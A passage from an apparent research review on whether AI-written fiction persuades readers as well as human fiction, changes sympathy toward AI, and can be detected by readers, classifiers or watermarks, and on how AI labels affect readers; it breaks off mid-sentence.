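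Moral concern for AI fell while language models were producing more and more text, but the polls don't show that AI-written stories failed to make people more sympathetic to AI, or that they made people less sympathetic.

Sympathetic stories could have slowed the decline without stopping it, but their effect can't be separated from the other changes between 2021 and 2026. Hundreds of millions of people began to use chatbots, and AI became a political issue. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the AIMS researchers, told Gault that negativity about "slop" (low-quality AI content), data centres and job losses had outweighed talk of AI's benefits. Everyone lived through the same events, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the sympathetic stories.

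The timing of changes in public opinion also doesn't show whether AI-written text makes AI seem more human. Sentience Institute reports that Americans became more inclined to see emotions and feelings in AI between 2021 and 2023, but that this perception had returned to its 2021 level by 2026. AI use and media coverage of AI grew very rapidly after 2023. The growth of AI text might therefore appear to make AI seem more human in the first two years and less human in the next three.

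The polls are also too imprecise to detect a plausible effect. Suppose one adult in ten had read AI-written stories that raised their respect for sentient AIs by 0.28 standard deviations, the average that Rahmani and colleagues found for attitudes. Even if none of that effect had faded, it would have raised the national figure by only about one percentage point, which is less than the margin of error of about three points in each AIMS wave. The overall fall from 75 to 64 per cent corresponds to about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily hide an effect of this size in either direction.

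A better survey would ask people which stories about AI they had read, separately from news and other material, and question them again later. AI-written fiction would still be hard to identify, because readers often don't know who or what wrote a story. The meaning of a fall in sympathy would also depend on whether most of those stories portrayed AI as a menace or as a victim.

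## Whether AI-written stories absorb and persuade as well as human ones

Whether AI-written stories portray AI favorably or unfavorably hardly matters if they don't engage readers. Premise 4, a claim about the source effect, is that these stories absorb and persuade readers about as well as human-written ones.

Readers may think a story is good, become absorbed in it, or change their beliefs because of it, but these don't always go together. Someone can race through a thriller they consider badly written, for example, without changing any of their opinions. Most comparisons of human and machine fiction measure only how much readers like it, which is a poor guide to influence. In *Leading and Misleading*, Hayes and Meader (2026) gave AI and human authors the same prompt to write texts that would persuade people to do something sensible or something foolish. The AI texts did better on every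 measure, but their lead was smaller for changes in attitudes and behaviour. Hayes and Meader conclude that the quality of a message is not a good measure of how well it persuades.

### ChatGPT against stories from persuasion research

*Can AI tell good stories?* (Chu and Liu, 2024) was the first direct test of whether machine-written stories change beliefs as well as human ones. Chu and Liu took human-written stories from earlier published studies, then gave ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, the descriptions and materials from those studies and had it write its own version of each story. The two stories in each pair therefore had similar subject matter but different writing. Because people had already supplied the ideas, the study mainly tested how well ChatGPT could carry them out.

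Chu and Liu preregistered all three experiments, each based on a different story. More than 2,000 people took part, according to their account in Discover Magazine. They used the crossed design described earlier, so some readers saw a false label. The table compares the AI texts with the human texts, and the AI label with the human label.

| Outcome | AI text compared with human text | AI label compared with human label |
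|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Lower in experiment 2, similar in 1 and 3 | Lower |
| Counterarguing | Lower in experiments 1 and 3, similar in 2 | Higher |
| Story-consistent beliefs | Generally similar | Lower |

Published accounts differ somewhat on absorption. In Discover Magazine, Chu and Liu write that readers generally found the human stories more absorbing in the three experiments, but their paper's abstract reports a difference only in the second. Both could be true if the averages favoured the human stories each time but the difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment. On persuasion, the University of Florida reports that people generally rated the AI stories just as persuasive as the human ones.

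"Similar" here means only that the experiments found no reliable difference. If the experiments were about the same size, each had roughly 350 readers per author. If the human story shifted beliefs by 0.28 standard deviations (the average effect on attitudes in Rahmani and colleagues' meta-analysis) and the AI story shifted them by half as much, an experiment of that size would fail to detect the difference about half the time, though three experiments would be less likely to all miss it. The results therefore make it unlikely that ChatGPT's stories had no persuasive effect when the human ones did, but ChatGPT's stories could still have been moderately less persuasive.

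The author named on a story's label affected readers more consistently than who actually wrote it. Readers who thought an AI had written a story were less absorbed, argued with it more and agreed with it less, whoever the real author was. *Know Your Author* found no such penalty in ratings of short fiction, but those ratings measured what readers thought of the stories, not what they believed about the world.

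### Fewer objections without deeper absorption

According to transportation theory, absorbed readers have little attention left for raising objections, so a less absorbing story should provoke more objections. ChatGPT's stories did not follow this pattern. In the second experiment, its story absorbed readers less than the human version but did not provoke more objections. In the first and third experiments, its stories were about as absorbing as the human versions and provoked fewer objections.

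Something other than absorption must therefore affect how much readers argue with a story. Chu and Liu suggest that ChatGPT's command of language and its logical coherence make its stories seem true to life. Readers may then have one less reason to object, because they find fewer details that make no sense, like the "false notes" that Green and Brock had readers circle in "Murder at the Mall".

A less flattering explanation is that readers may not bother to argue with a bland story because they hardly care what its characters decide. If readers objected less because ChatGPT's stories were more believable, those stories should also have changed more minds, which blandness would not predict. Readers generally ended up with similar beliefs after both versions, so the lack of objections does not seem to have made ChatGPT's stories more persuasive. That fits blandness slightly better, although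 a believable story might lose as much by being impersonal as it gains from its coherence. An experimenter could investigate this by having readers list their thoughts and counting objections to details separately from objections to the message.

These results fit poorly with Slater and Rouner's model, in which absorption reduces counterarguing and so makes belief change easier. They don't refute it, because the model doesn't require absorption to be the only thing that reduces counterarguing. The label results fit the model well, since absorption fell, counterarguing rose and beliefs moved away from the story's. But a label could produce all three changes by making readers suspicious. These results also mean that absorption scores can't replace measures of belief in judging the influence of AI-written fiction.

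### Two hundred stories from the same prompts

Three pairs of stories are a small sample of what people or language models can write. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) used 200 stories. The researchers gave 100 German students one prompt each, asking for a story "as entertaining as possible" of no more than 400 words on a topic such as a creative saleswoman. The students had 50 minutes and no internet access. ChatGPT, then running on the older GPT-3.5 model, received the same 100 prompts in September 2023. Ten students left out the title or wrote far too much, so the researchers recruited ten more to replace their stories.

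In a second study, 380 people each read one randomly chosen story. Nothing in the study mentioned AI until the end. All ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Student stories | ChatGPT stories |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 4.90 | 4.65 |
| Enjoyment | 4.89 | 4.94 |
| Appreciation (for example, "thought provoking") | 3.59 | 3.59 |
| Novelty | 3.99 | 4.08 |
| Seems to be by a professional writer | 3.34 | 3.28 |
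| Seems to be by an AI | 4.23 | 4.52 |

Only the difference in absorption was statistically significant. The students' stories absorbed readers more by 0.21 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from 0.01 to 0.41, so the true gap could be close to zero. Readers still enjoyed the two kinds of story equally.

The small difference in guesses about AI authorship could be due to chance. But people who had used chatbots a lot in the past year rated ChatGPT's stories as more likely to be by an AI, while those with little experience saw no difference. Readers who suspected an AI also reported less absorption and enjoyment. Suspicion may have spoiled the story, or a dull story may have made them suspicious. The researchers asked about AI last, so the order of the questions can't have produced the link, but that doesn't show which came first.

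Appel and colleagues also counted types of words to find out what made the students' stories more absorbing than ChatGPT's. Personal pronouns made up 11.4 per cent of the students' words and 8.9 per cent of ChatGPT's. The difference was largest for the first person singular, such as "I" and "my", at 2.8 against 0.2 per cent. ChatGPT used more words for positive emotions and fewer for time, space and movement. In the statistical analysis, pronouns accounted for 0.18 of the 0.25-point gap in absorption, and the differences in the other types of words did not reliably account for any of it.

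The researchers did not test whether adding pronouns to a story increased absorption. A high count may reflect something else that helps, such as a first-person narrator, dialogue or a character's private thoughts. In the health stories discussed earlier, first-person narration brought readers closer to the characters without reliably increasing absorption. Length is another possible explanation. The students wrote 406 words on average and ChatGPT 318, and the lengths overlapped so little that the analysis could hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of authorship.

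Appel and colleagues did not measure beliefs, so we can only infer how much this gap in absorption reduces persuasion. Green and Brock's word-search task lowered absorption by a similar amount, about 0.3 points per item, and removed roughly half of their story's effect on beliefs. If the lower absorption caused that loss, the gap could make ChatGPT's stories much less persuasive. But the task also distracted readers from the text, which a shortage of pronouns does not do, and Chu and Liu's less absorbing story did not provoke more objections. ChatGPT's stories therefore seem likely to lose less than half of their effect on beliefs.

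### Health stories and personalised stories

A language model can also adapt the plot to each reader, which a printed story cannot do. *Perfectly to a Tee (2024)* compared model-enhanced personalised stories with unenhanced stories, all about people working through difficulties. Paid online participants found the two kinds about equally authentic (4.92 and 5.03) but thought the enhanced ones conveyed their lessons better. Clear lessons could also be a drawback in fiction, since they might make the attempt to persuade more obvious.

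The effect of such stories on empathy is less consistent. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* found that people generally felt more empathy for human-written stories than for ChatGPT's. But they felt more empathy for a story ChatGPT wrote in response to their own than for a human-written story picked from a collection. A close match to the reader may have made up for weaker writing. However, *When a Story Feels Like Mine (2026)*, a study of model-written health stories for older adults, found that personalisation helped readers recognise their own struggles and possible ways of coping, but its effect on empathy for the narrator was unreliable.

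Empathy doesn't necessarily change political views either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,654 American parents, who read about two possible climates in 2050. Some read a factual report, some read AI-written letters from a stranger living in that year, and others read letters that appeared to come from their own child. Both kinds of letter increased concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or on donations to a tree-planting charity. The child's letters worked no better than the stranger's. Both kinds also made the better future seem less likely, which may have weakened their appeal.

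This experiment compared stories with facts, so it can show what the story form adds but not whether a human could have written better letters. The groups may also have differed, because the analysis included only people who had opened both scenarios. The final sample had 659 people who read the report, and 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups began at about the same size, more letter readers dropped out, and those who remained may have been unusually patient or interested in the climate.

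Two experiments in *The As-If Machine* had more success. Some participants wrote a story about their own life with suggestions from GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the first experiment (1,007 participants), the story was about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of funding cuts. In the second (894 participants), it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Other participants read a story by human experts on the same issue, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how far the personalised story exceeded each alternative, in standard deviations.

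| Outcome | Compared with the expert story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding feels relevant to one's own life | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite security feels relevant to one's own life | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The system made both issues feel closer to people's own lives, but it changed policy views much more on satellites than on the other issue, perhaps because few people had a settled opinion about satellites. Most people have also formed their views on AI rights with little experience of the subject, so those views might be easier to change too, although science fiction has already given many people strong images of AI.

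The expert stories set a low standard. Subtracting one column from the other suggests that support after the expert story on science funding was 0.06 standard deviations lower than among people who had written about something unrelated, and support after the one on satellites was only 0.13 higher. The expert stories also had different plots from the personalised ones. The expert story on science funding was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, while the personalised version was about the participant's own delayed care.

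The participants did most of the writing. They accepted 4,068 of the 23,496 suggestions, about one in six, and those who accepted more AI text did not change their views more than others did. The model mostly contributed physical detail, while the participants supplied feelings and first-person language. The 200 German stories showed a similar division, but in this study the developers had told the model not to attribute thoughts or emotions to the participant. The results are good evidence that a model can help people persuade themselves, but much weaker evidence about the effects of finished fiction.

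Absorption again mattered less than expected. The personalised stories increased it no more than the feeling of personal relevance could explain, and that feeling was more closely tied than absorption to changes in policy views. The researchers measured these responses together at the end, so they can't tell which caused which. But a story can apparently persuade because it is about the reader's own life, even if it is no more absorbing than another story.

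*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making (2025)* tested stories that a model had assembled to help people with different views on local issues understand one another. People trusted stories built mainly on experiences more than those built mainly on opinions (3.64 against 3.26). *AI vs. Human Voices (2024)* found that a human voice was more persuasive than an AI voice in correcting myths about COVID-19 vaccines, particularly when the message was a story, so the voice may also matter in audio fiction.

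### What a story adds to a model's arguments

Language models can change political opinions without telling a story. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, short model-written arguments moved support for policies by about 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports that such messages were about as persuasive as human ones when readers did not know the source. The evidence that models persuade as well as humans is therefore stronger for arguments than for stories.

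Storytelling does not appear to be a model's most persuasive technique either. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with various models. The researchers told each model to use one of eight approaches, including storytelling, appeals to the other person's moral values, and facts and evidence. Facts and evidence moved opinions most, by 10.6 percentage points. The next-best approach was about 0.9 points behind, and a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point on average.

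An anecdote in the middle of a political discussion is very different from a short story, however. The person already knows the conversation is about a disputed issue, so the anecdote can't hide the subject, and it competes with facts for a limited number of turns. People also choose to read fiction, but Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

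*ARGUS (2026)* examined ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. Replies that were more like stories were more likely to succeed. Features connected with readers' responses mattered more than structural ones such as a clear sequence of events, although more surprising replies were less persuasive. These are correlations, and members who tell good stories may also be better at arguing. But they suggest that a model could be more persuasive by combining story and argument, for example by having a character in a story about AI make a well-supported case for AI rights.

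### Old models and undemanding comparisons

All of these story experiments used models that are now generations out of date. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in the two main studies, and even *The As-If Machine*, published in October 2026, relied on a small model from the previous year. Newer models are much more capable, but that doesn't show how much more persuasive their fiction is. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model added 1.6 percentage points to its effect on opinions in conversations. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. A developer's choices about how a model should write could likewise strengthen or weaken its stories, whatever its general ability.

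Some of the weaknesses in the older stories seem easy to fix. If ChatGPT's 2023 stories were less absorbing because they rarely used "I", a person could have asked for a first-person narrator. Chu and Liu found that ChatGPT wrote longer sentences and paragraphs than human authors did, in a less varied style, and they suggest asking it for more varied tones. People who publish AI-written fiction can also ask for ten drafts and keep the best, which none of the main experiments allowed.

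The human-written stories were also a weak comparison, because the German students were not professional writers and were taking part for course credit. Appel and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI-written romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students. The University of Florida's *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?* used an even weaker comparison. Its "human" text was a ChatGPT story that the researchers had edited to add metaphors, similes and imagery. The Institute for Public Relations reports that the 260 participants followed both versions equally well and were equally involved in them emotionally. This shows that the edits made little difference, but it is not good evidence that AI can match a human writer.

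A small comparison with a famous author's work gave a similar result. Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, recruited 20 volunteers at a public library in northern Italy. They read a story by Alberto Moravia and two that GPT-4o had written in imitation of it, without knowing who wrote which. Moravia's story averaged 6.83 out of 10 and the imitations 7.33 and 7.42, differences that chance could easily have produced. Some readers found the imitations clichéd or preachy, and some found Moravia slow. Farrell asked only how much people liked the stories, and a preachy story might please readers but also alert them to its message.

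Text length also limits the evidence. Where researchers reported it, the texts ranged from about 200 to 1,800 words, while much fiction runs to hundreds of pages. A stock phrase or a tidy ending that readers don't notice in a 400-word story may irritate them by the tenth chapter. But a long serial also gives readers time to grow fond of a character, which could make it more persuasive than any of the texts tested. In the German study, absorption varied as much among ChatGPT's stories as among the students', so a result based on a single story could easily be misleading if that story was unusually weak or strong.

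Belief change remains the least-studied outcome, and almost all the evidence comparing finished human and machine stories on it comes from Chu and Liu's experiments. A better test would apply their measures to the many stories Appel and colleagues used, and add stories by professional authors and current models. If the human stories shifted beliefs by 0.28 standard deviations and the machine stories by 0.10, about 500 readers per author would give a good chance of detecting the difference. Measuring beliefs again a few weeks later would show whether the effects of the two kinds of story fade at the same rate.

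## Whether readers and software can detect AI-written stories

People might want to know whether a model wrote a particular story, whether a story is meant to change their minds, or how much of a large collection, such as a bookshop's new releases, came from models. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A reader who recognises ChatGPT's prose still doesn't know who wrote the prompt or what they wanted, and a reader who finds a story preachy still doesn't know whether a model wrote it. An analyst can estimate that a tenth of a thousand stories came from models without being able to identify any of them.

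Recognising the author doesn't necessarily make people reject the message. Participants in *A moral Turing test* often guessed correctly whether a human or an AI had written a justification, but overall they showed no preference for either source in their agreement ratings.

### Ordinary readers

*Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, is the most direct test with fiction. In its first study, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. People wrote three of the stories and ChatGPT wrote the other three, on comparable themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Half of the participants read that a person had written their story and half read that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

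Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for how engaging they were than the human-written ones, and that a human label raised ratings by a further 3 per cent. The comparison used only three human and three AI stories, so the difference may reflect those particular stories more than human and AI fiction in general. It also conflicts with the study of 200 German stories, in which the students' work was slightly more absorbing than ChatGPT's.

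These participants only rated the stories, but in two further studies another 905 people read both kinds and guessed who had written each one. They were right 39 per cent of the time in one study and 52 per cent in the other, and Sears and Weisberg conclude that they did no better than chance. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentions only the lower result, that four in ten people could identify the chatbot's stories.

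If guessing at random would give 50 per cent, and the two studies were about the same size, the lower figure of 39 per cent is too low to be bad luck. It suggests that many readers noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Weisberg has said that AI writing tends to be clearer and more direct, and that ChatGPT's versions usually stated their themes openly. Readers who expect machine prose to be clumsy might well credit the clearer story to a person.

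The fantasy author Mark Lawrence got a similar result from a less formal test on his blog in 2025. He posted eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by established authors. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters could not reliably tell them apart and preferred the AI stories. One reader commented under Lawrence's results post (2025) that they had voted while reading, and that their guesses had changed by the time they finished all eight. Comparing stories may help people judge who wrote them, but readers normally come across a story on its own.

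Results for other kinds of text are mixed. In an online quiz described in Lancaster University's *Original editions*, people judged 15 hotel reviews and were right 64.8 per cent of the time across 7,066 scored responses. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from the output of any of the six models tested. Neither result shows how well people would do with a novel, which gives them far more text to judge.

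### Experts and the clues they use

In Sears and Weisberg's studies, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI guessed better, while those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about literature did not. Similarly, only frequent chatbot users in the German study rated ChatGPT's stories as more likely to be by an AI. Familiarity with what models typically write seems to help more than familiarity with good writing. Sears and Weisberg recruited their participants on Prolific, whose users report more exposure to AI than Americans in general, so the wider public may be even worse at guessing.

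Professional experience with language does not guarantee accuracy either. Farrell describes a test in which 69 professional translators judged human and AI stories, and nearly as many got them the wrong way round as identified them correctly. As with the 39 per cent result, those who were wrong may have noticed real differences but misread them. In the news study, people with relevant expertise were more accurate, but accuracy fell after about 30 articles. Magazine editors may read hundreds of submissions in a week, so their accuracy may fall too.

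Many of the clues people use to spot AI writing are unreliable. Lancaster University's *Text editions* lists polish, repetition, detail, punctuation and formulaic structure as features that seem revealing. Human writers produce all of them, and anyone can prompt a model to avoid them.

Plot may be a better sign of AI writing than punctuation. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind studied more than 50,000 AI-generated short stories. The AI stories over-explained their themes and had tidy, single-thread plots. Human stories moved around more in time, and their main characters made more morally ambiguous choices. The AI stories also varied by model, with more dream sequences in ChatGPT's and more character description in Gemini's.

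The headline's claim that AI fiction is easy to detect can be true even though readers fail to detect it. A computer can find average differences across 50,000 stories, but these are of little use to someone reading a single story, because many human authors also write tidy plots and explain their themes. Readers who enjoy an explicit theme also have no reason to treat it as a sign that AI wrote the story.

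An explicit theme might help readers see what a story is meant to make them believe, but the story may spread a different belief. For example, a story could end with the moral that grief takes time, while assuming throughout that its chatbot narrator grieves. A reader might notice the moral, and even recognize that an AI wrote the story, without noticing that assumption.

### How detection software works

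Most detection programs are classifiers, trained on many texts by people and by models to predict which group a text belongs to. They learn which combinations of features go with each group, including many that readers wouldn't notice, such as the relative frequency of very common words. They then give each new text a score.

Another method uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The model calculates how likely each word is, given the words before it. Models tend to produce likely words, so a text made up almost entirely of them looks machine-made. But plain, conventional human prose is also predictable, and so is any famous passage that appeared many times in the model's training data.

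Either method requires a threshold, the score above which the program flags a text. A lower threshold catches more machine writing but also flags more human writing by mistake. A company can therefore advertise a high detection rate for a poor detector, so readers also need the false-positive rate, which is the share of human texts that the program wrongly flags. Both rates depend on the kind of text, and the detection rate also depends on which model wrote it. A program that works well on student essays generated by older models may do worse on a fantasy novel generated by a newer one.

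One way to measure false positives on fiction is to run a detector on novels from before 2020, when hardly anyone could have used a model to write one. Measuring how often it misses AI-written fiction is harder, because the test requires stories like those people actually submit, which they have prompted, selected and revised. Editing obscures the statistical pattern that the software looks for. It also makes some stories hard to classify, since a novel that a person drafted and a model polished isn't clearly human-written or AI-written.

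In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling the book in Britain after accusations on social media that AI had written most of it. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in WIRED, says that the detection company Pangram put the AI-generated share of the text at about 78 per cent. That figure is an estimate of how much of the book came from a model, not the probability that a model was involved. Ballard denies writing with AI and says that an editor used it to revise the self-published version. A detector cannot easily tell whether the author or an editor used AI, because the finished sentences might look the same in either case.

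### Watermarks

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork by hiding a pattern in the text as the model writes it. In one common design, the program uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the model's vocabulary at random into two halves before each new word. It then makes the words in one half, the favoured half, slightly more likely to be chosen. The split changes from word to word, so readers see only ordinary prose. Someone with the key can reconstruct every split and count how many words came from the favoured half.

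In a 400-word story without a watermark, about 200 words will by chance be ones the watermark favours, with a standard deviation of 10. A count of 260 is six standard deviations above that average, which would happen in about one unmarked story in a billion. This low rate of false positives is a great advantage over classifiers.

Editing weakens the pattern. If someone rewrites half of the story in their own words, the expected count of favoured words falls to 230, and roughly one unmarked story in 700 would reach that count by chance. If they rewrite all of it, or have a model without a watermark paraphrase it, the pattern disappears. The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts. In an 80,000-word novel, even 8,000 words with the watermark would produce an excess of about 1,200 favoured words, more than eight standard deviations.

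The main weakness of watermarks is that they work only if the developer adds them and lets other people check for them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, can leave the watermark out. The lack of a watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the text, even though finding one is strong evidence that a model did.

### What a flag is worth

The reliability of a flag depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common machine-written stories are. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of them written by models, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the machine-written stories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones. It will flag 95 machine-written stories and 9 human ones, so about one in twelve of the flagged stories was written by a person.

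The table shows how the results change with the share of machine-written stories. The last row replaces the detector with a reader who judges 65 per cent of each kind of story correctly, roughly the accuracy in the Lancaster quiz.

| Who judges | Machine-written share | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 50% | 475 | 5 | 99% |
| Detector | 10% | 95 | 9 | 91% |
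| Detector | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Reader | 10% | 65 | 315 | 17% |

If only 1 per cent of submissions are machine-written, more than half of the same detector's flags are false. A publisher scanning the work of established novelists, few of whom may use AI, therefore has less reason to trust a flag than a magazine that receives many machine-written submissions. The reader in the last row is too unreliable to judge individual authors, since five out of six accusations would be wrong.

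Yet even that reader's guesses can show what share of the stories is machine-written. The reader suspects 380 of the 1,000 stories, or 38 per cent, but would suspect 35 per cent if none were machine-written and 65 per cent if all were. Thirty-eight is a tenth of the way from 35 to 65, so a tenth of the stories are machine-written. The calculation can correct for wrong guesses in both directions because they are predictable on average.

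Such estimates need large collections and well-measured error rates. With 1,000 stories, this estimate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points; with 14,000, it would be under three. An error in the false-positive rate is a bigger problem because adding stories doesn't correct it. If the reader suspects 37 per cent of human stories instead of 35, the true machine-written share is under 4 per cent. Estimates from a good detector vary much less by chance, but an error in its false-positive rate can still distort them when machine-written work is rare.

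Researchers have begun to apply AI detection to whole markets. Holloway, in *News Summary*, describes a study by Tuhin Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, which found that books with signs of AI generation sold less well than human-authored ones. A few misclassified books would have little effect on such a comparison, though the error matters a great deal to their authors.

### When authorship is in dispute

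Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) notes that authors accused of using AI have lost publishing deals and that shops have withdrawn their books. Two disputes in 2026 show how little evidence can settle whether an author used AI.

In November the literary agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after a British publisher's scan with Pangram suggested that AI might have written it. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals being undone include one for two books in Germany. O'Connor Mertens says she wrote the novel herself. In a letter to colleagues, reprinted in a Substack note by Kathleen Schmidt, O'Keefe acknowledged that the author had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but these did not remove what O'Keefe called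 a "significant question-mark". Two other detectors reportedly did not flag the book.

Those two clean results are reassuring only if the other detectors miss few machine-written stories. A flagged story from the invented magazine has a 91 per cent chance of being machine-written. If two more detectors are as good as the first and don't flag it, the chance drops to about 3 per cent. If they miss half of all machine-written stories, it drops only to about 73 per cent, so a publisher can't just take a majority vote. Both figures assume that the detectors make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if their developers trained them on similar texts.

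Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, lost a two-book crime fiction deal reportedly worth $2.4 million in late July, after an editor accused him of using AI to write parts of his first novel, according to KWBU's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). Falade said that the story, characters and voice were his own, and offered time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), the agency had asked him about AI use during the submission process, but withdrew the manuscript because it could no longer substantiate his answers and parts of his account had changed.

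Drafts are evidence that a person wrote a story, since faking a long series of them takes effort, but they aren't proof. Several companies now sell software that records an author's typing and revisions, sometimes with a cryptographic timestamp. A timestamp shows that a file existed on a certain date, but not who composed the text. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out that someone can copy out a model's text by hand or use a program that imitates typing. Honest authors may also have patchy records, because they move between documents or dictate ideas into a phone.

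The Quebec novelist Thélyson Orélien eventually gave up trying to prove that AI had not written his novel. The book had dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, over allegations of AI use and separate claims of plagiarism, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026).

All these disputes involved books that publishers were buying or selling, or that a prize jury was considering, so somebody had a reason to investigate. A story on a free website rarely gets that scrutiny. Its readers have only their own judgement, and unless they know AI writing well, they seem to do little better than guess when judging a single short story.

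## What an AI label does to a story's effect

Readers rarely recognise a single AI-written story on their own, so they are most likely to learn that AI wrote it from a label. If they notice the label and believe it, it may lower their opinion of the writing, make the story less absorbing, put them off finishing it, or change what they believe about the world afterwards. The argument about AI-written fiction depends on the effect on readers' beliefs about the world, but researchers have measured opinions of the writing far more often.

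### Less absorption under an AI label

*Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments on labels, run shortly before ChatGPT appeared. People had written all the stories, so only the label differed between groups. In the first experiment, 325 people in a German sample read a story of 300 to 400 words about either a couple's last goodbye or a couple late for a flight. Beforehand, half read a short text about how creative AI produces stories, and the others read one sentence about an invented author, Mika J. Baker.

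On a scale from 1 to 7, readers' absorption averaged 4.35 under the AI label and 4.91 under the human one. This gap of 0.45 standard deviations is about twice the gap between the German students' stories and ChatGPT's. Readers were about equally unwilling to share the story under either label. They found it slightly less eerie when it was labeled as AI-written, although Messingschlager and Appel had predicted the opposite. More absorbed readers tended to report more eeriness, so they may have been rating the story's mood rather than their feelings about its author.

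In the second experiment, 489 Americans read the opening of either a contemporary story or a science fiction story. Both science fiction texts feature robots. In one, a girl talks to a sentient robot, and in the other, a woman travels through a wasteland called "Robot Country". Messingschlager and Appel thought that an AI might seem a more suitable author for such stories, but they allowed for the opposite result, because the robots could keep reminding readers of the label.

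The AI label clearly lowered absorption in the contemporary stories. Its effect was smaller in the science fiction, where the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The published effect sizes are 0.45 and 0.17, but these look too low, because the effect across all the stories was 0.44. Recalculating from the test results, with groups of equal size, gives about 0.63 for contemporary fiction and 0.24 for science fiction. So an AI label probably makes science fiction less absorbing too, but groups of about 120 readers were too small to show it reliably. The label may also have had less room to lower absorption in the science fiction, which absorbed readers less than the contemporary stories when both were labeled as human-written.

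A real label would probably have less effect than the one in the first experiment. The researchers excluded 71 of the 423 participants from the analysis because they could not correctly recall who had supposedly written the story. The text about AI was also longer than the one about Baker, and described a program that builds new stories from the structures of existing works. Readers might find that description more off-putting than a plain "AI-generated" label.

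### Lower ratings, same behaviour

The largest body of evidence on ratings comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, for which Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants rated the same poem or story after reading either that a person had written it or that an AI had. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent on average. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, puts the effect at 0.24 standard deviations and reports that it was significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

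*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an early version of the project, reported that disclosure made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories. After the team later found a penalty, they tried to remove it by varying the narrator's perspective, replacing human characters with animals, aliens or robots, having people first read about AI's impressive abilities, and giving the AI a name and a gender. Dolan reports that none of these changes worked reliably.

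In the statistical analysis, how authentic the writing seemed accounted for about nine tenths of the penalty for the AI label. But readers may have called the writing inauthentic largely because they had already decided they didn't like it, in which case this result does little to explain the penalty.

People who think less of a story don't necessarily treat it differently. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, showed 654 Americans a short biography of the author Jason Brown, followed by the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half of the participants also read that ChatGPT was the real author. The story stopped at a tense moment, and participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. The researchers then drew a price at random and held participants to their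 answers, so the offers were real.

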